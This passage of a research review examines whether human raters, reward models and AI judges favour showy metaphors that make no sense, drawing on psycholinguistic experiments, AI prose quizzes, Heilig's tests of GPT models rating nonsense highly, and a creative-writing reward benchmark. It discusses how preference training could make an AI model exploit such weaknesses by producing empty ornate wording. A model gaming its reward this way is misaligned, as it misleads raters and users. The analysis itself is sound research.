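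The more people said that a metaphor made sense, the more highly they rated it. The correlation was .94 in English and .93 in both Spanish and Chinese. When a metaphor made sense, people also attributed it to a human author. With correlations this high, there can't have been many metaphors that most readers liked but few could make sense of.

According to the abstract, people found meaning faster in the better metaphors, but the paper's analysis showed no reliable effect of quality on response time in any of the three languages.

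The procedure probably strengthened the link between finding that a metaphor made sense and liking it. Everyone had to decide whether a metaphor made sense just before rating it, which people don't usually do when they read. They also knew that a computer had generated most of the sentences, and the 1991 experiments suggest that this makes readers less charitable. Because nobody had to state a meaning, a sentence that seemed to make sense but didn't would have scored well on both questions.

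Littlemore and colleagues also tested Giora and colleagues' (2004) *optimal innovation hypothesis*, the idea that people take most pleasure in something new that still lets them recover something familiar. The title of Giora's paper, *Weapons of mass distraction*, is an example, because readers enjoy the new phrase while recognizing the old one. In Giora's experiments with puns and works of art, people preferred such cases to both conventional and highly unusual ones. An optimal innovation must make sense in both its new and its familiar reading, so the hypothesis predicts that an empty metaphor will disappoint.

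To test this, the researchers sorted their metaphors into three levels of novelty:

- *Conventional:* "education is a glowing lantern", which uses the common idea that knowledge is light.
- *Optimally innovative:* "indecision is a calm whirlpool", which gives a familiar image of lost control an odd twist.
- *Highly innovative:* "power is pure water", which they could not trace to any established way of talking about power.

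In all three languages, people rated the highly innovative metaphors much lower than the rest. They rated the moderately new ones about as highly as the conventional ones, whereas Giora's hypothesis predicts that the moderately new ones would rate higher. The evidence therefore supports only the half of the hypothesis that says people dislike too much novelty.

This result counts against the suspicion that readers admire empty metaphors, since such metaphors would most likely fall in the highly innovative group. But a bot that draws words at random is a poor stand-in for a modern language model, which chooses words that sound right together. "Memory is the grammar of light" has a familiar rhythm, and its nouns are common in literary prose. Readers might recover something familiar from its form alone, and so get some of the pleasure of optimal innovation without a second meaning. None of these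 experiments tested sentences of this kind.

### Beautiful or apt?

The strongest evidence that readers can admire metaphors regardless of meaning comes from *Aptness and beauty in metaphor* (McQuire, McCollum and Chatterjee, 2016). Twenty young adults, 20 published writers and 20 older adults rated 296 new metaphors of the form "The X is a Y" for aptness. Three other groups of the same kinds and sizes rated them for beauty.

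The researchers already had a measure of interpretability from earlier work, in which college students wrote down what each metaphor meant and three judges read the answers. A metaphor's score was the share of answers that at least two judges found plausible.

| Readers | Aptness and interpretability | Beauty and interpretability | Strongest correlate of beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | .427 | not significant | positive feeling (.395) |
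| Published writers | .407 | not significant | figurativeness (.285) |
| Older adults | .429 | not significant | positive feeling (.783) |

With 296 metaphors, a correlation of about .11 would have been statistically significant, so interpretability can account for little more than 1% of the variation in any group's beauty ratings. The paper's reported correlations contradict a sentence in it saying that older adults' beauty ratings rose with interpretability. Young adults rated "His children were his heartbeat" the most beautiful metaphor and "The coffee was a caffeine bullet" the most apt. Aptness and beauty ratings were unrelated among the young adults and the writers, and only modestly correlated among the older adults (.299).

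The set may have contained few metaphors that were really hard to interpret, since the researchers developed it for experiments on how the brain processes metaphor. A narrow range of interpretability would weaken any correlation with it. But interpretability still correlated at about .4 with aptness across the same 296 metaphors, so a narrow range can't be the whole explanation.

The result also complicates Thibodeau and colleagues' explanation of aptness ratings by fluency, or ease of understanding. If fluency also made metaphors beautiful, everyone should have found familiar metaphors more beautiful. The published writers found them slightly less beautiful, with a correlation of −.227 between familiarity and beauty.

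These beauty ratings look like a case in which b, the weight on sense in the formula r = a·s + b·m, is close to zero. That would be enough for the weak claim, but the strong claim requires a negative b, which none of the groups showed. The study also does not show that people who found a metaphor beautiful could not explain it, because the people who interpreted the metaphors were not the ones who rated their beauty.

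Liking closely followed sense in the study by Littlemore and colleagues, but ratings of beauty did not in the study by McQuire and colleagues. Differences in materials and questions may explain this. Littlemore and colleagues included many metaphors that seemed senseless to most people, and they drew attention to sense before asking about quality. McQuire and colleagues used carefully composed metaphors and asked only about beauty. Readers may dislike obvious nonsense but otherwise pay little attention to how much a sentence means.

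### Many meanings or none

Critics often praise a metaphor for being open to several readings, and there is some evidence that ordinary readers agree. Jacobs and Kinder (2017) reanalysed the literary metaphors collected by Katz and colleagues to find what predicted their ratings of goodness. As Littlemore and colleagues report, metaphors with many interpretations were rated higher than those with few. Ratings also rose when the vehicle was more concrete and more positive than the topic. In their own English data, Littlemore and colleagues found no effect of concreteness and a preference for more negative vehicles, so these preferences do not seem very stable across sets of metaphors.

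A reader in a hurry could confuse a metaphor that has many meanings with one that has none, because in both cases no single meaning comes to mind. The same confusion may affect Katz and colleagues' norms, which include the number of possible interpretations as one of ten dimensions. Readers could have given a metaphor a high score because they felt it might mean all sorts of things, even if they had none of them in mind.

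A metaphor can also mean something that neither of its parts suggests. In *Empirical Studies of Poetic Metaphor*, Glicksohn and Goodblatt describe an experiment by Tourangeau and Rips (1991) that used a line by William Carlos Williams: "Your knees are a southern breeze – or a gust of snow." Participants rated two interpretations. One, that the knees are always in motion, relied on a feature that knees share with wind and snow. The other, that they are "pleasantly surprising and thrilling", used qualities that people wouldn't normally list for knees or for wind and snow. For metaphors like this one, participants overwhelmingly preferred the second kind of interpretation. If we judged the line only by counting shared features, we would have found it nearly meaningless. But the researchers supplied the interpretations, so the experiment didn't measure how many readers would have found one on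 their own.

Readers also differ in how much ambiguity they enjoy. *The Effect of Context on Metaphor Paraphrase Aptness Judgments* (2018) mentions a study in which "high-span" readers, presumably those with a larger working memory, found metaphors more apt when they had more interpretations, while low-span readers found them less apt. Two raters could therefore disagree about how apt a metaphor is even if it makes sense to both.

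Grouping readers' explanations by meaning, as Roncero and de Almeida did, could help separate rich metaphors from empty ones. Suppose 20 people explain a metaphor. If their explanations fall into four meanings that fit the passage, each shared by several people, the metaphor is ambiguous. If they give 20 unrelated meanings and few of them fit, the metaphor may well be empty, even though everyone offered an explanation.

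### What a paid rater faces

Readers may be more likely to admire an empty metaphor if they defer to its author, read in a hurry or expect it to be deep. A person paid to compare chatbot answers is more exposed to some of these influences than to others.

Authority is probably the weakest of the three when people rate answers. The rater usually knows that language models wrote both answers, much like the readers who thought a computer had written the comparisons. If anything, this should make the rater less patient with obscure phrases. Because the rater knows this about both answers, it can't favour one over the other the way Haverals and Martin's labels did. A weaker kind of authority remains when the subject is unfamiliar. A rater who knows little physics may assume that a baffling comparison in an expert-sounding answer would make sense to a physicist, much as Sperber's readers trust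 a respected philosopher.

Haste is more likely, since the answers are long and a rater may have many to read. Glicksohn and Goodblatt stress that insight into a poetic metaphor takes time, and they cite Gerrig's distinction between "time-limited" comprehension, which has to meet a deadline, and "leisurely" comprehension. But hurried readers aren't necessarily easier to impress. In Littlemore and colleagues' experiment, English speakers took about 3.5 seconds on average to say that a highly innovative metaphor made no sense, and about 4.3 seconds to say that it did. A hurried reader who asks whether such a metaphor makes sense may therefore be more likely to dismiss it. A hurried rater may never ask, though, and the instruction to pick the better answer doesn't require it. None of these experiments varied reading time to test whether readers admire more nonsense when they are rushed.

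How much depth a rater expects depends on the prompt. Someone comparing two poems about grief expects lines that take some thought, and may give an obscure one the benefit of the doubt, while someone comparing two explanations of a tax rule expects to understand them straight away. According to *The Effect of Context on Metaphor Paraphrase Aptness Judgments*, McCabe (1983) found no clear correlation between a metaphor's aptness on its own and its aptness in context, so results for isolated sentences may not carry over to either case.

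The prompt may also determine what raters mean by "better." A rater comparing the tax explanations presumably cares about aptness, meaning whether a metaphor captures the rule, and McQuire and colleagues' readers rated metaphors as less apt when they were harder to interpret. A rater comparing the poems may simply choose the more beautiful one, and in the same study beauty was almost unrelated to whether people could say what a metaphor meant.

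## Do human raters prefer showy figurative prose?

In preference training, a rater compares two texts and picks one. Researchers and at least one newspaper have asked readers to make similar comparisons between passages by language models and by human authors, and readers have often picked the model's. For these results to support the suspicion that preference training rewards empty metaphors, the models' passages would need to contain more striking metaphors, and readers would need to have chosen the passages for that reason.

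### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz by Roose and Thompson with five pairs of short passages. One passage in each pair came from a famous book or poem. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was given that passage and wrote its own version in its own voice. Readers picked the passage they thought read better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text.

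A blog post, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, gives the result for each pair and reprints the passages:

| Human passage | Share choosing it | Subject of Claude's version | Figurative language in Claude's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | Atoms made in stars | Matter "forged" in stars, "stellar furnaces" |
| McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | A church without a roof | Almost none |
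| Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | The cost of magical healing | A "scar on the world", interference that "ripples" |
| Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | A dead owl | Feathers the colour of wet bark, a wing "reaching for flight" |
| Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | A letter with several meanings | Very little |

The human passages won 48.8% of choices on average. Without the Sagan pair they would have won 52.3%, so that pair accounts for the AI's entire lead. (These shares put the AI average at about 51%, so the figure of 54% may count readers rather than choices.)

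Metaphor probably doesn't explain Claude's one clear win. Its science passage calls stars furnaces, but the resemblance is obvious, and most of the passage states facts, such as that the calcium in our bones came from stars. Sagan's passage argues more abstractly that science is a source of spirituality. Readers may have preferred the concrete facts or disliked the talk of spirituality. The church passage has hardly any metaphor, yet it did as well as McCarthy's, which depends on a comparison between war and stone.

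The blog post's author, who says they have no training in literary analysis, preferred the human text in every pair and argues that Claude's metaphors are worse. The post tests McCarthy's comparison of war to stone by replacing stone with other objects, which quickly shows how much the choice of stone matters. War is like stone because both endure, both existed before people did, and neither depends on what people think of it. Marshmallows fail this test because they did not exist before people, and pebbles fail because they do not last especially well.

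The post criticizes the healing passage most strongly, though readers liked it almost as much as Le Guin's. It objects that a fever that "will rise again somewhere" is not an example of a remedy's cost, and that Claude never explains how a wound closed by magic could scar the world. These are reasonable complaints about the argument, but the metaphors still make sense, because most readers could probably explain that curing one person harms something else. In a fantasy story, the fever that moves elsewhere may even be literal.

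One commenter, who also chose the human text five times out of five, thought that Claude's versions lacked metaphor and spelled out every implication, and blamed RLHF for this. Someone replied that the model does attempt metaphors, but that they make no sense. So even readers who dislike this prose disagree about whether it has too few metaphors or bad ones.

In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read objects more broadly that people want to prefer human writing, so in a quiz like this they may first guess which passage a person wrote and then choose that one. If they associate clean, simple prose with people and strange or difficult prose with machines, they will choose the AI text by mistake. Haverals and Martin's experiment with false labels makes this plausible, since it showed that readers favour text they believe a person wrote.

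Read also notes that the quiz closely resembles the rating step of RLHF. But paid raters usually have no human author to look for, so a preference that comes from guessing the author would not carry over to training.

### Poems that were easier to understand

The best-known result of this kind is older and comes from Porter and Machery (2024), who compared poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5, a model now several generations out of date. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, explains that Porter and Machery used five lesser-known poems by each poet and the first five that the model produced when they asked for a short poem in that poet's style.

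In one of the study's two experiments, each participant rated five human and five AI poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, imagery, meaning and profundity. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the 696 participants were in three groups. The researchers told one group that people had written the poems, another that AI had, and the third nothing about who wrote them. The third group rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

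Porter and Machery attribute the AI poems' higher ratings to their being more straightforward. In their other experiment, people guessed who had written each poem and explained why. They used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Readers therefore seem to have given lower ratings to the kind of poem they found harder to make sense of. That conflicts with the strong claim, which predicts that a lack of sense would raise ratings.

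Rhyme is a large confound in this comparison, however. Davis examined 49 of the AI poems, leaving out one that copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Forty-two were in four-line stanzas, and nearly all rhymed in a simple pattern. Many readers like rhyme, and it can make a poem feel easy to take in even if the poem means little.

The AI poems were not showy either. Davis found no original or interesting metaphor in the collection, and not much outright nonsense. The senseless lines he did find are mostly clumsy. In an imitation of Emily Dickinson, the speaker watches a bird hop along the grass "And felt the world amass", apparently because "amass" rhymes with "grass". Davis contrasts this with a line by Dante Gabriel Rossetti in which skies "scatter and amass", where the meaning is clear because clouds do both. In another imitation, the speaker suggests that we might "simply sit and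 fold".

People rated whole poems, so the results can't show whether such lines lowered a poem's score. Readers who enjoyed the rhyme and mood may not have noticed the lines, which would fit the weak claim. But that would mean they overlooked a failed line, whereas the people who called random buzzwords profound were responding to the nonsense itself.

Davis also recalls an older experiment that gives the suspicion a little more support. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without their authors' names. George Orwell later wrote that the students had praised some "completely spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a magnificent sonnet by John Donne. The students seem to have preferred showy verse to better but more demanding verse. But the verdict on Noyes is Orwell's, and bombast can have a clear meaning.

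### Expert and general readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the choices of expert and general readers. They asked 28 writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave the same instructions and sample passages to three leading models of 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

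The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better-written excerpt from pairs of one human and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In a second condition, the researchers used versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned (trained further), each on one author's complete works.

| Readers | AI text chosen, models with instructions only | AI text chosen, models fine-tuned on the author's books |
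|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | about 27% | 58% |
| General | about 57% | 70% |

The second column comes directly from the paper. The first is derived from the paper's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. Such ratios can make a preference look stronger than it is. The 70% in the table, for example, corresponds to an odds ratio of 5.42, because the ratio divides odds of 70 to 30 by odds of 30 to 70.

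Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same experiment with 131 general readers and decide each pair by majority vote. When the models were given only instructions, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs, while general readers preferred it in 44.0%.

The choice of raters could therefore reverse which text preference training rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the general readers' choices would score the AI text about 0.3 points above the human text on average, while one fitted to the experts' choices would score it about 1 point below.

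The general readers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement score was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would need many comparisons to learn their slight shared preference.

Both groups had to give reasons, and the general readers' reasons mostly suggest that they did not prefer obscure writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that these readers praised writing that flowed well or was easier to follow, and used words like "moving" and "beautiful" without saying what produced the effect. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a writer famous for long sentences. Experts more often discussed particular metaphors and images and how these served the theme, and they criticised overwriting.

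Readers can find an excerpt easy to follow even if one of its metaphors is hard to understand. Given two excerpts about art and New York, a general reader chose the first as easier to follow, though it said that the "bundled debt of midtown was merely a muse to a Greek woman's pen", which is hard to paraphrase, at least out of context. The reader's explanation did not mention this metaphor. An expert preferred the second excerpt and found the first one's treatment of the idea "rather simplistic".

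Another pair imitated the novelist Marilynne Robinson. In the excerpt by a fine-tuned AI model, a woman's absence is "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". An expert quoted that sentence and admired its rhythm. A general reader called a different sentence, about a berry whose taste comes partly from memory, "a beautiful image". Both sentences make sense. The narrator misses the woman so much that her absence feels like company, and the berry tastes better for having been imagined. However, neither reader's praise depended on what the sentence meant, and both might have praised a meaningless sentence in the same way.

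Some experts doubted their own standards after learning that they had chosen AI text. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier excerpt over the more original one.

Fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce published prose, not to win comparisons as preference training does. The three models in the first condition were commercial chatbots whose style came partly from preference training, and both groups liked their prose less than that of the fine-tuned models. Among general readers, the models' share of votes rose from about 57% to 70% when the style of published novels replaced the chatbot style. That share should have fallen if raters' choices had given the chatbots a showy style that ordinary readers love. The comparison is not exact, since the second condition covered only 30 of the 50 authors and one of the three models.

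### The faults that writers marked

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) records in more detail what trained writers dislike about AI prose. Eighteen writers edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and gave a reason for each of their 8,035 edits. The most common reasons were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and cliché (17%). "Purple prose", which the researchers defined partly as using too many metaphors to convey little information, was less common than any of these.

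That may understate how ornate the models' prose usually was, because the prompt told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language, though they often failed to. Three writers edited the phrase "numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" in one paragraph. Two called it a cliché, and one of them shortened it to "The numbers stared back". The third deleted it as unnecessary.

A riddle that glares arguably makes no sense, but the study had no separate category for such metaphors. The researchers built their seven categories from terms that eight writers used in a pilot study, and they filed "mixed metaphor" under purple prose. Writers could also choose "Other", but did so only ten times, for complaints that included mixed metaphors and unclear meaning. This doesn't show that senseless metaphors were rare, because a writer could have marked one as awkward wording, purple prose or cliché.

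Still, the number of clichés suggests that these models' figurative language was more often stale than obscure. A cliché is nearly the opposite of an empty metaphor, because everyone already knows what it means. In the imitation experiment, experts were less likely to choose excerpts that an AI detector rated as more machine-like, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that effect. General readers were no less likely to choose such excerpts.

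### Metaphorical and literal slogans

None of these comparisons isolates metaphor. *E.A.R.T.H* (Peng and Mao, 2025) comes closer. It reports human ratings of advertising slogans generated with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. Metaphorical slogans averaged 4.09 and literal ones 3.99.

This is weak evidence that people prefer metaphor, and even weaker evidence that they prefer empty metaphor. The difference is only a tenth of a point, and the study did not test whether people understood the slogans. The metaphors may also have been ordinary. One slogan from an early stage of the process, "Elevate Your Life. Ignite Your Soul", uses familiar metaphors for improvement and enthusiasm.

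Peng and Mao's way of selecting slogans is more interesting for the weak claim than the ratings are. At the main filtering stage, they calculated a score for each slogan:

score = 0.4 × novelty + 0.4 × surprise + 0.2 × relevance

Novelty measured how far a slogan's meaning was from the prompt, surprise measured how improbable its wording was under the model, and relevance measured its similarity to the prompt. Novelty and surprise together had four times the weight of relevance, and no part of the score measured whether the slogan made sense. A slogan such as "Your soul is a green battery" could score well on all three. The formula shows how easily someone who wants creative language can write a reward that doesn't check whether the language makes sense, but Peng and Mao chose the weights themselves, so it isn't evidence of what human raters prefer.

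### A disputed prize

In May 2026, the magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Scroll.in reported that the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi then pointed to passages in the story that he thought were typical of ChatGPT. If he were right, experienced literary judges would have preferred a machine's style to that of thousands of human entrants.

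The evidence about who wrote the story is as follows:

- Nazir insists that it is his own work, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).
- The AI detector Pangram concluded that this story and two other writers' stories involved at least some use of AI. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that such detectors are unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English.
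- *Granta* put the story through Claude, which answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The magazine's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said of the accusation that "perhaps we never will know".
- The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines and concluded that they had not used AI, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

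On 30 June the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. Only the Foundation's inquiry looked at how the story was written, and it supports Nazir. The detector and the chatbot were given only the finished text.

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, faced similar allegations and was also cleared, Bartlett (2026) reports for NPR in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*. The case has raised questions about racial bias and about who gets to define human writing.

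The Commonwealth dispute therefore shows that readers can disagree sharply about the same style, not that experts chose AI prose. Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called Nazir's story "poetic", while readers on social media thought its style resembled a chatbot's. We can't tell from either reaction whether readers could explain the story's metaphors.

### Time, expertise and instructions

Raters who work for AI developers may judge under different conditions from the readers in these studies, which could change how they respond to metaphors that sound apt but make no sense.

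Two 450-word excerpts take nearly four minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but someone could pass that check in 40 seconds without reading most of the text. The general readers earned about $15 an hour, so four minutes of their time cost about a dollar. Lambert's price range for a single human preference starts at a dollar, but that price may also have to cover recruitment and checking.

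The writers who edited AI paragraphs typically took three hours for 25 paragraphs of about 205 words each, roughly eight times as long per word as reading alone. Some of that time went into rewriting, but working slowly also let them mark about eight faults per paragraph. A rater reading at normal speed would probably miss many of them.

Haste could still make raters either more or less likely to prefer an empty metaphor. Researchers could use response times to compare the same people's quick and slow choices, which could help show which effect occurs. Chakrabarty and colleagues recorded the time spent on each comparison, but they describe using it to remove careless participants.

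Having to give reasons may also affect which text people prefer. The readers in their experiment had to explain each choice in two or three sentences that referred to the text. This encourages people to read more closely, but it could also favour qualities that are easy to name, such as clarity. A rater who only clicks on the better answer may rely more on a general impression.

Expertise made the largest difference in these studies, but it has to match what the rater is judging. An MFA-trained writer may recognise an overwritten metaphor in a short story but be unable to tell whether a comparison in a physics answer makes sense. A physicist might notice that the comparison is wrong without objecting to its style.

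The instructions also affected the results. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked general readers which excerpt better captured an author's style, the readers chose the prompted models' text about 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance. When asked which excerpt was better written, they chose it about 57% of the time. Readers didn't have to explain a metaphor to answer either question, so they could follow the instructions carefully and still choose an excerpt with a meaningless one.

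## Do reward models and AI judges favour nonsense?

A model that scores text for training can favour a passage without working out what its metaphors mean, as a hurried human rater can. The consequences are larger with a model than with a single rater because developers may use the same model to score every answer in a training run.

Three kinds of model can do this scoring, and a finding about one kind may not hold for the others:

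- A *sequence classifier* is the conventional reward model, which gives a score without reasons.
- A *generative reward model* has also had special training in judging preferences, but it writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.
- An AI judge, in the simplest case, is a general-purpose language model without this special training.

A chatbot acts as an AI judge whenever someone asks it to rate a paragraph out of ten. Its ratings affect training only if a developer uses them as a reward.

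### Heilig's experiments

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, ran the most direct test of whether AI judges like nonsense. He started with three plain sentences: a man walked down the street, it was raining, and he saw a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions and asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate the literary quality of each out of ten. According to The Star, he repeated the test many times with words from different categories, including bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon.

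The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. The models gave a high rating to one in which a "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", with an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found the same pattern in OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest when he ran his tests. Switching on their "reasoning" features did not prevent it.

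In that sentence, a corpus is a body or a collection of texts, a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data, and the eschaton is the end of the world. The pooling may be left over from the rain, and the hash may have something to do with surveillance. But the sentence has no stated topic, so there is nothing to compare its several vehicles with. "Memory is the grammar of light" at least has a topic, memory, even if its ground is hard to find.

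Heilig considers the sentence nonsense, and most readers would probably agree. But a determined reader could take it as a vision of a world dying under surveillance.

The newspaper gives no scores, so we can't tell how the ratings changed from one version to the next. They may have risen all the way to the most extreme version, or they may have peaked while the text was ornate but still made sense, and then fallen a little. In the second case, the models would have penalised the loss of meaning, but not enough to bring the rating down to that of the plain original.

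Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and had the models evaluate them. The nonsense raised some ratings and lowered others. A consistent preference for nonsense would have raised them every time, so part of the effect may be that strange phrases make a model's judgments erratic.

Later models complicated the tests. After publishing details of a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". This suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases might also have reached the model through ordinary training data, or "literary experiment" may just be a reasonable description of very odd prose. Whatever the cause, tests of newer models need new sentences, because a model that labels a senseless sentence an experiment may judge it more generously, much as readers in 1991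 were more patient with comparisons that they thought poets had written.

### Changing one thing at a time

Heilig's method is a kind of *counterfactual test*. The tester changes only one thing in a text and has a model score both versions, so the tester can attribute any difference in score to that change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* tested "rather than" clauses this way, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested features such as jargon and vagueness, which reward models and AI judges favoured more than people did.

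That second result is relevant here because Heilig's sentences are full of jargon and extremely vague. But jargon usually means something to a specialist, and a vague sentence usually has at least a little meaning. A reward model that scores jargon or vagueness highly could therefore favour empty metaphors without rewarding their lack of meaning itself.

Each step in Heilig's versions made the text both more literary and less meaningful. In the formula r = a·s + b·m, s is how striking a text is and m is how much sense it makes. Suppose the plain text has s = 0 and m = 3, and the nonsense has s = 3 and m = 0. If a = 1, the nonsense scores 3 and the plain text scores 3b, so the nonsense scores higher whenever b is below 1, whether b is 0.5, 0 or −0.5. The ratings therefore support the weak claim's premise that sense counts for too little, but they can't show that a lack of sense is an advantage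 (b < 0).

The evidence for the strong claim lacks a comparison with ornate writing that makes sense, such as "The rain sewed the street shut behind him, and the camera never blinked." Most readers could explain that the rain hides the way back and that the camera is watching like an eye. If the models rated such sentences above equally ornate nonsense, their ratings would depend partly on sense.

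### Would people do better?

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, was not involved in the research. He told AFP, in a story carried by The Star, that the effect could "short circuit" an AI's rational judgment. But he doubted that people are very different, since almost all forms of intelligence have biases and blind spots.

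Pennycook and colleagues' experiments support him, because people found random buzzwords more profound than mundane facts, which is much the same preference Heilig's models showed. But people rated motivational quotations higher still, and Heilig's experiment included nothing equivalent. So we can't tell from these studies whether the models are more prone than people to overrate nonsense.

The same weakness could still do more harm in a model, because one model may judge thousands of texts and its errors don't cancel out the way different people's partly do. Shevlin said that this could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", such as the review of journal submissions by language models. In preference training, the weakness can be exploited even if nobody knows about it, because the learning algorithm makes any wording that raises the reward more common.

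Heilig was also concerned that preferences could carry over from one generation of models to the next, because companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work during development. He said he had found this in his testing. The effect persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which fits his account. But models from the same company also share much of their training data and methods, which could produce the same preferences in each model separately.

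### Agreement with human choices

Heilig tested chatbots, not the reward models that developers train for the purpose. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested both reward models and AI judges on creative writing. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. They built it as follows:

1. Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts.
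2. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every prompt.
3. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers because of serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.
4. Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining answers from 0 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 3 (creative and good enough to publish).
5. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point, and they found no confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

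They then counted how often each model favoured the text that the annotators preferred. Flipping a coin would give 50%.

| Type of model | Number tested | Average agreement | Range in English | Average on English poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classifiers | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% | 50% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 65% | 56.8–81.8% | 69% |
| AI judges | 14 | 53.9% | 46.4–68.7% | 65% |

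Only one of the three generative reward models reached the 81.8% accuracy given in the abstract, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, no better than the best sequence classifier. Reasoning made no consistent difference among the AI judges. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, agreed with the annotators on 48.1% of English pairs, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no reasoning mode, agreed on 68.7%. This is consistent with Heilig's finding that reasoning did not stop GPT models from favouring nonsense.

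Ying and colleagues describe the average for sequence classifiers as statistically indistinguishable from chance, but the four models differed widely. RM-Mistral-7B agreed with the annotators on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, which coin flips would almost never produce. AceMath-7B, at 46.8%, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so there was little reason to expect it to judge fiction well. The paper also gives AceMath and a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out one of the two suspect rows would raise the average only to about 53.5%.

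The pairs are also less well matched for length than the abstract suggests. In English, the preferred texts average about 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A model that always favoured the longer text would probably have done better than chance, so the familiar bias towards length can't explain the poor results.

### Why chance agreement is not a liking for nonsense

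These figures don't show whether reward models can tell good writing from nonsense, because the benchmark contains very little nonsense. The filter removed some of the worst answers, and the annotators reserved a score of 0 for incoherent ones. The rejected English texts had a median score of 2, which the guidelines define as competent but predictable, and the preferred ones had a median of 3. A typical English pair therefore consists of a creative text and a dull one that makes sense. A model that does no better than chance on such pairs has failed to recognise creativity as the annotators understood it, but it might still reject nonsense consistently.

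The overall figure reveals little about whether a reward model favours empty metaphors. Suppose that in 5% of pairs exactly one text contains an empty metaphor, and that the annotators always prefer the other text. A reward model that always preferred the text with the empty metaphor would score 52.7% overall if it agreed with the annotators on 55.5% of the remaining pairs. A reward model that never preferred that text would get the same score with 50.2% agreement on the rest, but would have the opposite effect in training.

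The annotators' guidelines do make the results slightly more informative. Annotators had to consider whether a text avoided "vague, grandiose statements" and whether ornate or complex sentences made it less fluent. The guidelines also gave the use of "quantum" outside science as an example of the awkward wording found in formulaic texts. A model that strongly favoured lofty vagueness should therefore have preferred the rejected text whenever the two differed in this respect. If that happened often, its agreement with the annotators would have fallen below 50%, as long as it did no better than chance on the other pairs.

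In one genre, English scripts, the 14 AI judges agreed with the annotators only 32% of the time on average, and 13 of them scored below 50%. The percentages suggest that there were only about 23 pairs of scripts, but so many judges are unlikely to have erred in the same direction by chance. They must have shared a preference for something that the annotators disliked or ignored, though not necessarily for showy language. The researchers told the judges to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance, while the annotators' guidelines for scripts covered believable dialogue, stage directions and clear motivation. A judge concentrating on style could have undervalued a script that would work well on stage.

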